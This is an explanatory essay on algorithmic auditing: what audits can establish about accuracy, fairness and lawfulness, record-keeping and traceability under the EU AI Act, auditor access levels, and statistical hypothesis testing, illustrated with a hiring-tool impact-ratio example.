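# What algorithmic auditing can and cannot establish about accuracy, fairness and lawfulness

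## What an algorithmic audit is and what kind of claim it makes

An algorithmic audit is an independent examination of a decision system against stated criteria that ends in reported findings. The system might rank job applicants, flag benefit claims as possible fraud or estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past data, while others follow rules that people wrote. Both kinds make or shape decisions about people who can rarely see how the system works. An audit lets someone other than the system's builders check it. The auditee is the organisation whose system is examined.

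Suppose an employer screens job applicants with a scoring tool and invites everyone above a cut-off score to interview. Over a year, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool advances 500 of the men and 420 of the women. A group's selection rate is the share of its members that the system advances, so the rates are 50% for men and 42% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, which for the women is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio is above that threshold, although 80 fewer women than men were invited to interview.

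An audit of this tool has five parts. The target is the tool and its cut-off. The criterion is the standard, threshold or rule against which the auditor judges the system, in this case an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The evidence is the log of 2,000 outcomes, and the finding is that the ratio was 0.84, which met the criterion. The fifth part is someone who can act on the finding, either the employer, which could move the cut-off or drop the tool, or a regulator with power over the employer.

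Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, argue that audit criteria should be conditions an auditor can verify or observe, and precise enough to permit an unambiguous opinion. "Was the women's impact ratio at least 0.8?" meets this requirement, but "Is the tool fair?" does not, because two competent auditors could read the same log and disagree. Lam and colleagues also cite ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial statements, under which criteria should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The four-fifths threshold is easy to understand but much less complete, because a tool could meet it while picking applicants at random.

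*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a relation to a forum, a body that can demand information, discuss it and impose sanctions. An audit supplies only the information. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) likewise stresses that other people have to understand an audit's results and use them. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) observes that developers do not necessarily change or withdraw a product after a bad result.

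### Two definitions

The term "audit" has no settled meaning. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that when a law calls for an audit, the word may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous review by independent people with access to the data.

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as any independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its explicit or implicit aim. This excludes checks by the engineers who built the system, though a separate team in the same company can qualify as independent. Because the target must be concrete, the definition also excludes abstract studies of fairness with no bearing on anyone's decision and experiments on models that researchers trained purely for illustration. It does allow auditors to test a related system in place of the target.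 For example, one audit of Proctorio, a company that sells exam-monitoring software, tested OpenCV, the open-source library on which the product is built. Strictly, the result is about OpenCV, and it extends to Proctorio's product only if the company left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

*Auditing AI*, a 2026 MIT Press book by eleven authors writing as The Marquand House Collective, gives the other definition. As quoted by Diakopoulos, it defines an audit as a "rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system. This definition emphasizes method. It also allows a vendor's own promises to be the criterion, so an auditor might test a vendor's statement that its scores predict job performance.

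The two definitions cover different work. A product team's careful test of its own system would meet the book's definition but not that of Birhane and colleagues, while a careless outside investigation would meet only theirs. The difference is smaller in practice, because the book treats the auditor's independence as a central issue even though its one-line definition omits it. An examination that is independent, methodical and tied to stated criteria meets both definitions.

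### Origins

Algorithmic auditing developed from field tests for discrimination and from financial auditing. In a field test, researchers or their confederates take part in a process they suspect is discriminatory. They might send employers résumés that show equal education and experience, assign the names "Emily" and "Lakisha" at random, and count the replies. Because the names are assigned at random, a reliable gap in replies points to the name as the cause. Tests with actors who apply in person give weaker evidence of the cause, because two people always differ in more than one respect.

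*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) credits the original audit studies to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development in the 1970s. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a co-author of the MIT Press book, dates the beginning to the civil rights movement of the 1960s. A timeline in Penn HCI teaching slides starts with British anti-discrimination law from the same decade. These dates are consistent if the testing began in the 1960s and was first called auditing in the housing studies.

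When Sandvig and colleagues proposed using the method on algorithms, they saw that the findings would describe something different. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords and drew no conclusion about any particular landlord. An algorithm audit usually targets one named system, so it can support much more specific conclusions about that system but is poor evidence about the rest of the market. The ratio of 0.84, for example, applies to one employer's tool, not to hiring software in general.

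Metaxa counts the case of SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines provided to travel agents, among the earliest known AI audits. Rival airlines noticed their flights missing from its search results and compiled data on the pattern, and the US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation. The president of American Airlines did not deny the bias and defended it as the reason for building the system. Sandvig and colleagues recount that in 1984 the Board required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. The rivals had evidence and a regulator with the power to act before there was an explicit rule against what the Board termed "display bias".

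Financial auditing examines records and controls. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how auditors in the 1950s, when accounts were first automated, kept to manual procedures and audited "around the computer". In the 1970s, the Equity Funding Corporation scandal and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build internal controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly. Raji and colleagues took from finance, aerospace and medical devices the practice of keeping a document trail at each stage of development. They designed an internal audit to run before a product's launch. A dedicated team of employees sets the scope, maps the people and components involved, collects documents, tests the system and considers whether to proceed.

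A field test measures a difference in treatment, while a financial audit produces an opinion on whether accounts conform to a standard. Many algorithmic audits do both. In the hiring example, 0.84 is a measurement, and "meets the four-fifths criterion" is an opinion about conformity.

The two traditions still disagree about whether an audit requires the cooperation of the entity being audited. Metaxa describes AI audits as work that outside researchers typically do without that entity's consent. Lam and colleagues value such work as public scrutiny but hold that an audit in the strict sense requires formal access to the system. The disagreement is partly about the word "audit", but it also concerns evidence, because an auditor with black-box access, who can submit inputs and see outputs, can support fewer conclusions than one with white-box access, who can inspect the code and parameters.

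### Who audits, and which part of the system

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a field scan of people and organisations involved in algorithmic auditing, sorts auditors by their relationship to the organisation they audit. First-party auditors belong to that organisation, second-party auditors work for it under contract, and third-party auditors have no contractual relationship with it.

Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after a first-party review found that it discriminated against female applicants. The case made headlines in 2018, but the public seldom learns the results of such reviews. In a third-party audit, the news organisation ProPublica found that a score used to predict reoffending falsely flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend at higher rates than white ones. Second-party audits have caused more disputes over what they should be called. Academics under contract to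 pymetrics, a candidate-screening company, examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. The company then marketed the study as a "third-party audit", although it had paid for the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Many researchers objected in an open letter.

Scholars also disagree about whether an auditor paid by the auditee can count as external. Birhane and colleagues class any auditor with a contractual tie to the auditee as internal, including the "independent auditors" that the EU's Digital Services Act requires for large online platforms. Lam and colleagues, most of whom work at an auditing firm, accept a paid auditor as external if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as is normal in finance. Readers therefore learn little from the word "independent" unless they know who chose and paid the auditor and who controlled publication.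 HireVue, another screening company, for example, commissioned an audit and made the final report available only under a non-disclosure agreement.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) distinguishes an audit's independence, which depends on who does it, from its scope, which is how much it covers. Diakopoulos divides scope into governance, the model and the application. A governance audit of the employer would cover who approved the scoring tool, who may change the cut-off and what happens to complaints. An audit of the model would involve running the scoring program on test cases. An audit of the application would cover the tool as the employer uses it, with its actual applicants, cut-off and recruiters.

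The ratio of 0.84 is a finding about the application, since it could change if the employer raised the cut-off, even if the model stayed the same. A model that passes in the laboratory may also contribute to discriminatory outcomes once recruiters start to use it, which Groves gives as a reason to repeat audits. A company may also have sound governance, such as an excellent complaints procedure, and still use a tool with a bad ratio.

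### Assurance, certification and related terms

Writers often use "audit" interchangeably with several related terms. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), for instance, counts conformity assessment and regulatory certification as kinds of audit. The terms differ in who issues the statement and what it asserts.

| Term | Who issues it | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic audit | An auditor independent of the team that built the system | The system met, or failed to meet, a stated criterion |
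| Impact assessment | Usually the organisation that builds or uses the system | These harms could follow, and these matter most |
| Assurance | An auditor or assurance practitioner | Readers may rely on this conclusion to a stated degree |
| Conformity assessment | The maker or, in some cases, an outside body | The product meets the legal requirements for sale or use |
| Certification | An authorised certification body | A product, process or management system meets a defined standard |
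| Accreditation | An accreditation body, often a national one | A certifier or other assessor is competent and impartial |

An audit differs from an impact assessment in its output. Lam and colleagues expect an audit to reach a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. An impact assessment can end with an open list of risks, ranked by priority. For the hiring tool, that list might include the risk of excluding applicants with unusual careers, for which nobody has yet set a threshold.

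Assurance is the degree of confidence an auditor states in a conclusion, given the work done. ISAE 3000 distinguishes two levels. For reasonable assurance, which is high but short of certainty, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the tool met the criterion." Limited assurance involves less work, and the auditor states the conclusion negatively, as in "we found nothing to make us believe that the tool failed the criterion." The negative conclusion is considerably weaker, because an auditor who examined less had fewer chances to find a problem.

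Audits also differ in what the auditor gives assurance about. In what Lam and colleagues call direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests. In indirect verification, the auditee runs them and the auditor examines the evidence and the procedures behind it. Lam and colleagues prefer indirect verification, partly because they think auditors lack critical distance from their own tests, but they concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping. An auditor who ran the tests can state that the ratio was 0.84, while one who verified the employer's tests can state that the employer had a sound procedure for calculating the ratio and produced adequate evidence of the result.

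Conformity assessment belongs to product law. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool carries out the assessment itself and signs a declaration of conformity. For certain other systems, a notified body can carry out the assessment. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes a notified body as an independent organisation designated by a member state. A declaration of conformity therefore does not prove that an outsider has examined the product.

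The meaning of a certificate depends on what was certified. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers the management system, so a company can be certified under it even if no certifier has calculated an impact ratio for its hiring tool. Accreditation concerns the assessor, not the tool. AI auditing has little of either so far. Groves found no formal certification schemes or professional bodies for algorithm auditors in the technology sector in 2024. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, draw on financial auditing to argue that governments should mandate audits and reserve them for professional auditors.

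### The form of an audit claim

A full audit claim states that a specific version of a system, used on a specific population in a specific period, met a specific criterion with a stated degree of confidence. For the employer, the claim might be that version 4 of the tool, with its cut-off at 60 points, met the four-fifths criterion for women relative to men when used on the 2,000 people who applied for warehouse jobs between January and December, with reasonable assurance. According to Diakopoulos, the MIT Press book sets a similar standard for a strong audit, which should be clear about the questions it left out, the thresholds it applied and the limits of its data.

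People who repeat an audit's claim tend to shorten it, and each omission removes a limit on what the evidence supports. For example, they may leave out which version of the model was tested. If the vendor retrains the model on new data in January and releases version 5, the old finding is still true of version 4, which nobody uses any more. Applying it to version 5 requires a further test showing that the update did not change the relevant behaviour.

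An audit finding can be seriously misleading when it is reported without the population it applies to. Penn Engineering reports that Metaxa's group tested chatbots on questions about US abortion law and found average accuracy of about 78% across the 50 states. Accuracy was 99% in Vermont and 44% in North Dakota, so a North Dakota resident who relied on the average would greatly overestimate how accurate the answers were for their state.

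The same thing can happen to the hiring tool without any change in how it treats an individual. Suppose it advances 70% of applicants with warehouse experience and 30% of those without, whatever their sex. If 500 of 1,000 men have experience, 350 + 150 = 500 advance. If 300 of 1,000 women do, 210 + 210 = 420 advance, and the ratio is again 0.84. In a city where 500 of 1,000 men but only 100 of 1,000 women have experience, the tool still advances 500 men but only 70 + 270 = 340 women. The ratio falls to 0.68, and the same version of the tool fails the same criterion.

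The audit period matters because a full-year figure can hide changes within the year. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply in each half of the year, and 250 men advance each time. If 175 women advance in the first half and 245 in the second, the total for women is still 420. The ratio of women's advancement rate to men's is 0.84 for the year, but 0.70 for the first half and 0.98 for the second. An auditor who reported only the full-year ratio would be correct, but the report would not show how the tool treated women who applied in March.

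An audit finding stated without its criterion usually becomes a claim like "an independent audit found no bias". Such a claim lends itself to audit washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to give a system credibility it has not earned. The employer's log does not support that claim. The tool would fail a criterion that allowed a gap of at most five percentage points between selection rates, because the gap is eight. The log cannot be used to test accuracy, because it does not record how well the applicants did or would have done the job.

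Confidence is the easiest element of an audit claim to leave out, because the claim still sounds complete without it. It depends partly on the amount of data. If 10 of 20 men and 8 of 20 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is exactly 0.80, and one more or one fewer woman advancing would change it to 0.90 or 0.70. Confidence also depends on what the auditor checked. One auditor might take all 2,000 records from the tool's own log, confirm that no applicants are missing and recalculate the rates. Another might accept a spreadsheet of totals from the employer and check the division. Both would arrive at 0.84, and a reader told only that the tool "met the four-fifths rule" would not know which checks were done.

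## Records: how a decision is made reviewable and traceable

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from the log of 2,000 outcomes, but cannot tell from it why one woman who applied in March got no interview, or which version of the tool scored her. To answer those questions a year later, the auditor has to rely on what the employer and its vendor recorded at the time.

A decision process is reviewable if an outsider can examine how an organisation designed, ran and used it. A particular decision is traceable if someone can follow it back to the data, model version, settings and people behind it. An employer may have enough minutes, test reports and yearly totals for an outsider to review its hiring process, but lack the records needed to trace a particular rejection.

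*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) derives reviewability from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. Courts reviewing these decisions generally ask whether the process was proper, not whether the outcome was right. For example, an official must consider all relevant information and no irrelevant information. A reviewer can check this in an automated process by examining the factors the designers chose, the training data and the data entered for the case, without needing to understand the model's inner workings. Cobbe and colleagues borrow the law's approach but not its standards, so a reviewer can also use the method on a private employer and apply whatever criterion is relevant there.

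In *Outlining Traceability* (2021), Kroll argues that traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in enough detail to explain why it behaves as it does. A trace of the March rejection would therefore go back beyond version 4 and its cut-off to the managers who decided that the company needed a score.

### What to record at each stage

The first records concern purpose and procurement. Cobbe and colleagues suggest documenting what the system is for, why the organisation wants it and what it replaces, and keeping board minutes, consultants' reports and any impact assessment. If the minutes show that the employer bought the tool to reduce staff turnover, an auditor knows that testing whether high scorers pack boxes faster would not show whether the tool serves that purpose. The contract also matters because the vendor owns much of the evidence.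 In an Australian case that Cobbe and colleagues mention, an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and its intellectual property was protected. A buyer can avoid this by writing audit rights and a duty to supply information into the contract.

Records of training data should cover where the data came from and everything people did to it afterwards. One format is the datasheet, a standard set of questions about why a dataset was created, what it contains, how its creators collected and cleaned it, and what uses suit it. Some of the most important choices concern proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the designers want to know. For example, a vendor that wants to predict "good employees" might train a tool on past managers' ratings. The tool then learns to predict ratings. An auditor can examine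 that choice only if somebody recorded what the ratings stood for and which alternatives the team rejected.

Cobbe and colleagues list the records to keep for the model itself, which are the type of model, the settings used in training, the variables and their weights, the approaches that developers tried and discarded, and the test results. A reviewer may be able to use these to rebuild the model at least partly. A version label is useful only if it identifies one exact state of the software. If the vendor patches "version 4" without renaming it, the label covers two different tools. The cut-off needs a separate entry with its own dates because the employer can change it without changing the model.

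For each case, the log should contain the input as the tool received it, the output, the time, the version and any errors. It should also include what the recruiter saw on the screen and any explanation the tool generated. Cobbe and colleagues stress that these entries must record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to diverge from the manual.

The log should cover human review in particular, identifying who reviewed the recommendation, whether they followed or overrode it, when, and why. Staff may also use unapproved tools. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, quotes a participant who described the lack of traceability as a "significant issue" at an organisation where people copied AI-generated text into their work without recording its source. If a recruiter pastes an application into a chatbot and rejects the applicant based on its summary,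 the hiring tool's log will not show that step.

Changes after launch also need to be recorded. *Statement 4* of the Australian government's AI technical standard suggests logging the system version and who modified the system, under what authority and why. Cobbe and colleagues would also record the consequences of decisions, such as how the organisation told people the result, and the history of audits and disclosures.

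They recommend recording only information that is accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who will call for an account. If everything is recorded, an auditor may be unable to find the relevant entries in a huge archive, and storing personal details about every applicant is itself a privacy risk.

### Reconstructing one rejection

Suppose the woman who applied in March complains, and the employer has kept the following records.

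| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application form | 26 months of warehouse work |
| Input to the tool | 14 months of warehouse work |
| Version and cut-off | Version 4, cut-off 60 |
| Output | Score 58, "reject", 9 March, 10:14 |
| Human review | Recruiter 7 confirmed at 16:02; application form not opened |
| Notice to applicant | Rejection email, 10 March |

The auditor runs the archived copy of version 4 on the stored input and gets 58, which matches the log, so the tool worked as built. The auditor then compares the stored input with the application form and finds that the software that reads the forms had misread 26 months as 14. With the correct figure, version 4 gives 63, which is above the cut-off. The recruiter could have caught the mistake but confirmed the rejection without opening the form. In the impact ratio, this woman is one of the 580 women the tool did not advance, and no calculation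 on the totals would have revealed the error.

If the log left out the model version, a reviewer could not be sure why rerunning the stored input gave a different score. By the time of the complaint, the vendor has released version 5, which gives a score of 61 instead of 58. An older version might have scored her, or somebody might have changed the input or the score afterwards. Running every archived version could narrow the possibilities, but two versions can give the same score, and the vendor may not have kept them all.

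The missing version number also undermines the audit's main finding. Suppose the vendor tried version 5 early, on 100 of the men and 100 of the women who applied in December, and it advanced 50 of the men and 80 of the women. Version 4 advanced 450 of the other 900 men (50%) and 340 of the other 900 women (37.8%). Its impact ratio was 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. Without version numbers, the auditor sees only the combined ratio of 0.84 and attributes it to version 4.

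Unlogged overrides create a different problem, because they can hide where a disparity arose. Suppose recruiters can reverse the tool's recommendation, and the log stores only the final status of each applicant. The tool might have recommended 500 men and 380 women, a ratio of 0.76, after which recruiters added 40 women. Or it might have recommended 500 men and 460 women, a ratio of 0.92, after which recruiters removed 40 women. Either way, the final count is 500 men and 420 women, a ratio of 0.84. The employer should examine the tool in the first case and its recruiters in the second, but it cannot tell from the log which case occurred. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead by suggesting that a problem lies somewhere it does not.

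### What a good log proves

A complete, unaltered log establishes what happened, when, and who did it. A US security control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SA-8(22) Accountability And Traceability*, calls for a trustworthy system that records actions and can uniquely identify the entity on whose behalf each one is taken. If three recruiters share the login "Recruiter 7", the employer's log doesn't meet this standard, because the login doesn't identify which of them acted.

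Engineers often chain log entries to make later changes detectable. The software gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone edits an entry, its code changes and no longer fits the entry after it. An insider with full control of the log could recalculate every later code, so the employer should regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider. Chaining does not show that the log is complete, because an event that was never logged leaves no gap in the chain. The auditor has to check for missing events against a separate source, such as the number of applications the careers website received.

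Nor does chaining make an entry true. The figure of 14 months would sit in a perfectly intact chain.

Even a true and complete record doesn't establish whether the decision was correct, fair or justified. The records of the March case show that the woman scored 58 on faulty data. They don't show how well she would have done the job, and the corrected score of 63 is only the tool's rating. If the vendor trained the tool on the decisions of managers who rarely hired women, good documentation would let an auditor discover this, but the auditor would still need a criterion to judge it by. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper about software engineering with AI agents, makes a similar point about technical standards. The standards define traceability as the degree to which one can establish relationships between items such as requirements and tests, and organisations approximate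 it with ticket numbers and build numbers. Some of the definitions go partway towards justification, but the paper argues that no instrument in the traced record settles whether a step was justified.

### The AI Act's record-keeping duties

The EU's AI Act requires many of these records for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. It divides the work between the provider (here the vendor) and the deployer (here the employer).

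| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and keep it current |
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
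| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

These duties do not yet bind anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

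The amendments left Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 unchanged. They changed Article 11 so that small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger firms, may supply the required documentation on a simplified form. Outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments must accept the form.

Article 12 requires logs to serve certain purposes but rarely specifies their contents. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which covers uses such as picking faces out of a crowd. According to *Article 12 record keeping*, those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who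 verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring tools. A regulator could argue from the three purposes that a hiring log needs the model version and the recruiter's identity, but the article mentions neither. Technical standards may eventually specify what such logs should contain, but by October 2026 only one of the standards meant to support the high-risk rules had appeared, and it covers quality management.

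The ten-year retention period applies to documents about the system, while the minimum for logs is six months. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a software project's guide, instead applies the ten years to the logs of high-risk systems. Under the six-month minimum, the record of a rejection on 9 March could be gone by mid-September, years before the tool's technical documentation. An auditor who began work in January on the previous year's applicants might find half the year's logs missing. The Act says that the period must suit the system's purpose, which could justify keeping logs longer, but data protection law limits how long an employer may hold personal data without good reason.

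### Complete records or paperwork

There is little evidence on how complete such records are. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically records information about its system, and 47% said it still keeps some records by hand. Only 15% agreed that their organisation was failing to record something it should or would prefer to record, while 16% reported problems in existing records, including missing details and inconsistencies that nobody could reconcile.

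These figures describe what respondents had noticed, and most had five years' experience or less. People usually discover a gap when they try to use a record, and only 11% reported that an outside organisation had queried or challenged theirs, so the true share with defective records is probably higher than 16%. The 87% figure could also include logs that would be useless for the March complaint. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, starts from the premise that a record's contents and organisation matter as well as its existence. Drawing on earlier research, Verma and colleagues say that AI documentation is often incomplete. Developers who work on several projects at once tend to regard it as time-consuming and optional, and the requirements are less clear than in a field like healthcare.

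One objection to record-keeping duties is that they produce paperwork written for auditors. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable". An organisation can become good at that without making better decisions. The survey by Chappidi and colleagues offers some support for this objection. Twenty-three respondents said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping, and one described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after the audit. A chained log would have preserved both sets of changes, but it could not have stopped people from entering convenient figures. However, of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive.

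In an earlier work, *Accountability in Computer Systems* (2020), Kroll accepts part of the objection, holding that transparency is useful only insofar as it serves accountability. Records that nobody with power over the employer ever reads do not serve accountability.

Without records, an auditor cannot connect a test to any real decision. The auditor can run version 5 of a system on thousands of invented applicants and learn a great deal about that version, but only a record can establish that it rejected a particular person, using a particular cut-off and particular inputs. Field tests are a partial exception, because the researchers observe the live process and keep their own notes, but they still don't learn what happened to any particular real applicant.

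An auditor can test whether records make decisions traceable by trying to reconstruct a sample of them. For example, the auditor could draw 40 rejected applicants at random and try to reconstruct each case from application form to final email. A few failures would show which fields are missing. Forty successes would be encouraging but would not prove that the records are complete, because if 7% of all cases were impossible to reconstruct, a sample of 40 would still include none of them about one time in 20.

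## What the auditor can see, and what can be inferred from it

Logs record how a system treated past applicants. To find out how it would treat others, or why it scores people as it does, an auditor has to examine the system itself. The auditee usually decides how much access to give. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) add "outside-the-box" access to the black-box and white-box kinds. It covers material such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations are still black-box.

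### Outputs only

An auditor with black-box access to the hiring tool can test it on invented applicants. The auditor might take 500 applications, change only the applicant's sex on each, and count how many scores change. Such tests can cover people who have never applied, and the auditor can run them before the employer starts using the tool.

The results also describe the particular tool being audited. Developers can produce many different models from the same training data, training method or design, so an auditor who sees only those cannot say how the finished model behaves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, therefore argue that black-box access, the ability to run the model, is the minimum for a meaningful audit. For a criterion about selection rates, they doubt that the auditor needs more than this access and a realistic set of applicants, because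 the criterion concerns only the tool's results.

Casper and colleagues stress that a system has far too many possible inputs for an auditor to test them all through its outputs, so a failure that affects an unusual combination of traits can go unnoticed. The auditor also cannot study the system's parts separately. In the March case, a black-box auditor would see an application with 26 months of experience go in and a score of 58 come out, but would not learn whether the form-reading software or the scoring model had made the mistake. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after an incident, assigns lower evidentiary confidence to conclusions based only on a system's external behaviour.

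### Internals

If the tool is a simple points formula, an auditor with white-box access can answer some questions just by reading it. A formula that deducts half a point for each month out of work does so for every applicant, including those the auditor didn't test. In a neural network with millions of parameters, individual parameters rarely have such a clear meaning, so the auditor needs further methods. One is to calculate gradients, which measure how much the output would change after a tiny change in each input. The auditor can use gradients to search directly for applications that a trivial edit would turn into rejections.

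An auditor can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact about the user from the model's internal values. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. A tester could read many conversations without finding any pandering, but it would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt to users' politics if no classifier could recover them from its internal values. An auditor could probe the hiring tool for applicants' sex in the same way. A successful probe would be weaker evidence than a failed one, because a model can encode a fact without using it in the score.

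How much access to a model's internals adds to an audit depends on the question. Casper and colleagues base their case for white-box access largely on research into attacks on image and language models, where gradients help researchers find failures that other searches miss. They acknowledge that thoroughly analysing large models remains an open problem. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compares evidence from outputs and internals over 60 cases, and explicitly does not claim that white-box access generally improves audits. It includes a useful control that pairs each case with internal evidence from the wrong case, to check whether the evidence is relevant or merely looks technical.

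Developers object that white-box access could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that never releases the parameters, or work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, under confidentiality rules like those in finance. Black-box access also carries some risk, because an outsider could in theory reconstruct a model with enough queries. In the essay *Auditing AI* (not the MIT Press book of the same title), Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues therefore suggest capping the number of queries.

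### Surrounding material

Some questions are about the developer rather than the model, such as whether the vendor knew about the gap between men and women before it sold the tool, and which alternatives it rejected. The answers are in documents, internal test reports and the memories of staff. Diakopoulos notes that audits of governance tend to use qualitative and journalistic methods to establish who knew what, and when. Interviews can reveal decisions that nobody wrote down, but staff may forget or have reasons to withhold information, so the auditor should compare their accounts with the records.

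Such material can expose a problem that tests would take years to find. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017 Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes". The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who read the training objective earlier could at least have asked the company to justify the weighting, but could not have calculated its effect from the objective alone.

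Internal test results also help an outside auditor decide what to examine. If the vendor has already tested for differences by sex, the auditor can spend their time on age or disability.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

Whatever the access, the auditor has to get from limited evidence to a conclusion. Cen and Alur treat this step as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure that starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the data would be unlikely were it true. They write a requirement as a function g of the system f, which complies if g(f) is zero or less. For the four-fifths criterion, g(f) = 0.8 − r(f), where r(f) is the impact ratio the tool would produce across the whole population of likely applicants. An auditor who presumes compliance tests

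- the presumption: g(f) ≤ 0 (the tool complies)
- against the alternative: g(f) > 0 (the tool does not comply).

The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn the presumption, here the auditor. If the auditor presumes non-compliance instead, the two hypotheses swap and the burden falls on the employer.

The ratio of 0.84 is exact for last year's 2,000 applicants but only an estimate for the wider population. A 90% interval gives the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. The auditor can reject a presumption of compliance if the whole interval lies below 0.8, or a presumption of non-compliance if it lies above 0.8. Either way, the risk of a wrong rejection is about 5%. In the table, the tool always advances half of the men.

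| Applicants in the data | Ratio | 90% interval | If the auditor presumes compliance | If the auditor presumes non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 men, 50 women | 0.68 | 0.46 to 1.01 | No violation shown | Compliance not shown |
| 1,000 men, 1,000 women | 0.84 | 0.78 to 0.91 | No violation shown | Compliance not shown |
| 4,000 men, 4,000 women | 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.87 | No violation shown | Compliance shown |
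| 4,000 men, 4,000 women | 0.70 | 0.67 to 0.73 | Violation shown | Compliance not shown |

An auditor could truthfully report "no statistically significant evidence of a violation" for each of the first three rows. In the first row, the ratio is far below the threshold, but 100 applicants are too few to rule out chance. The same finding can come from a compliant tool or from too little data, so it doesn't show that the tool complies.

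The auditor's choice of presumption affects how much evidence the employer has reason to produce. If the auditor presumes compliance, an employer with a bad tool benefits from handing over as few records as possible. Cen and Alur see this incentive in New York City's law on hiring tools. Bias audits under that law need enough data for statistical significance, but the rules do not state the presumption. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the employer has to supply enough evidence to pass. At the rates in its log, it would need about 5,400 applicants instead of 2,000. It could add records from earlier years, if version 4 was already in use and the logs still exist, or let the auditor run the tool on more test applications.

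The reversal is hard on small employers. With 50 applicants of each sex and 25 advancing from each group, the ratio of selection rates is 1.00, but the confidence interval still extends down to 0.72. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) addresses this with three verdicts. The system passes if the interval lies entirely within the tolerance and fails if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass and should lead to more data collection. Huang and Hooker borrow the approach from drug regulation, where a manufacturer has to show that two medicines are equivalent, and argue that the firm should bear the burden of proof because it controls the system.

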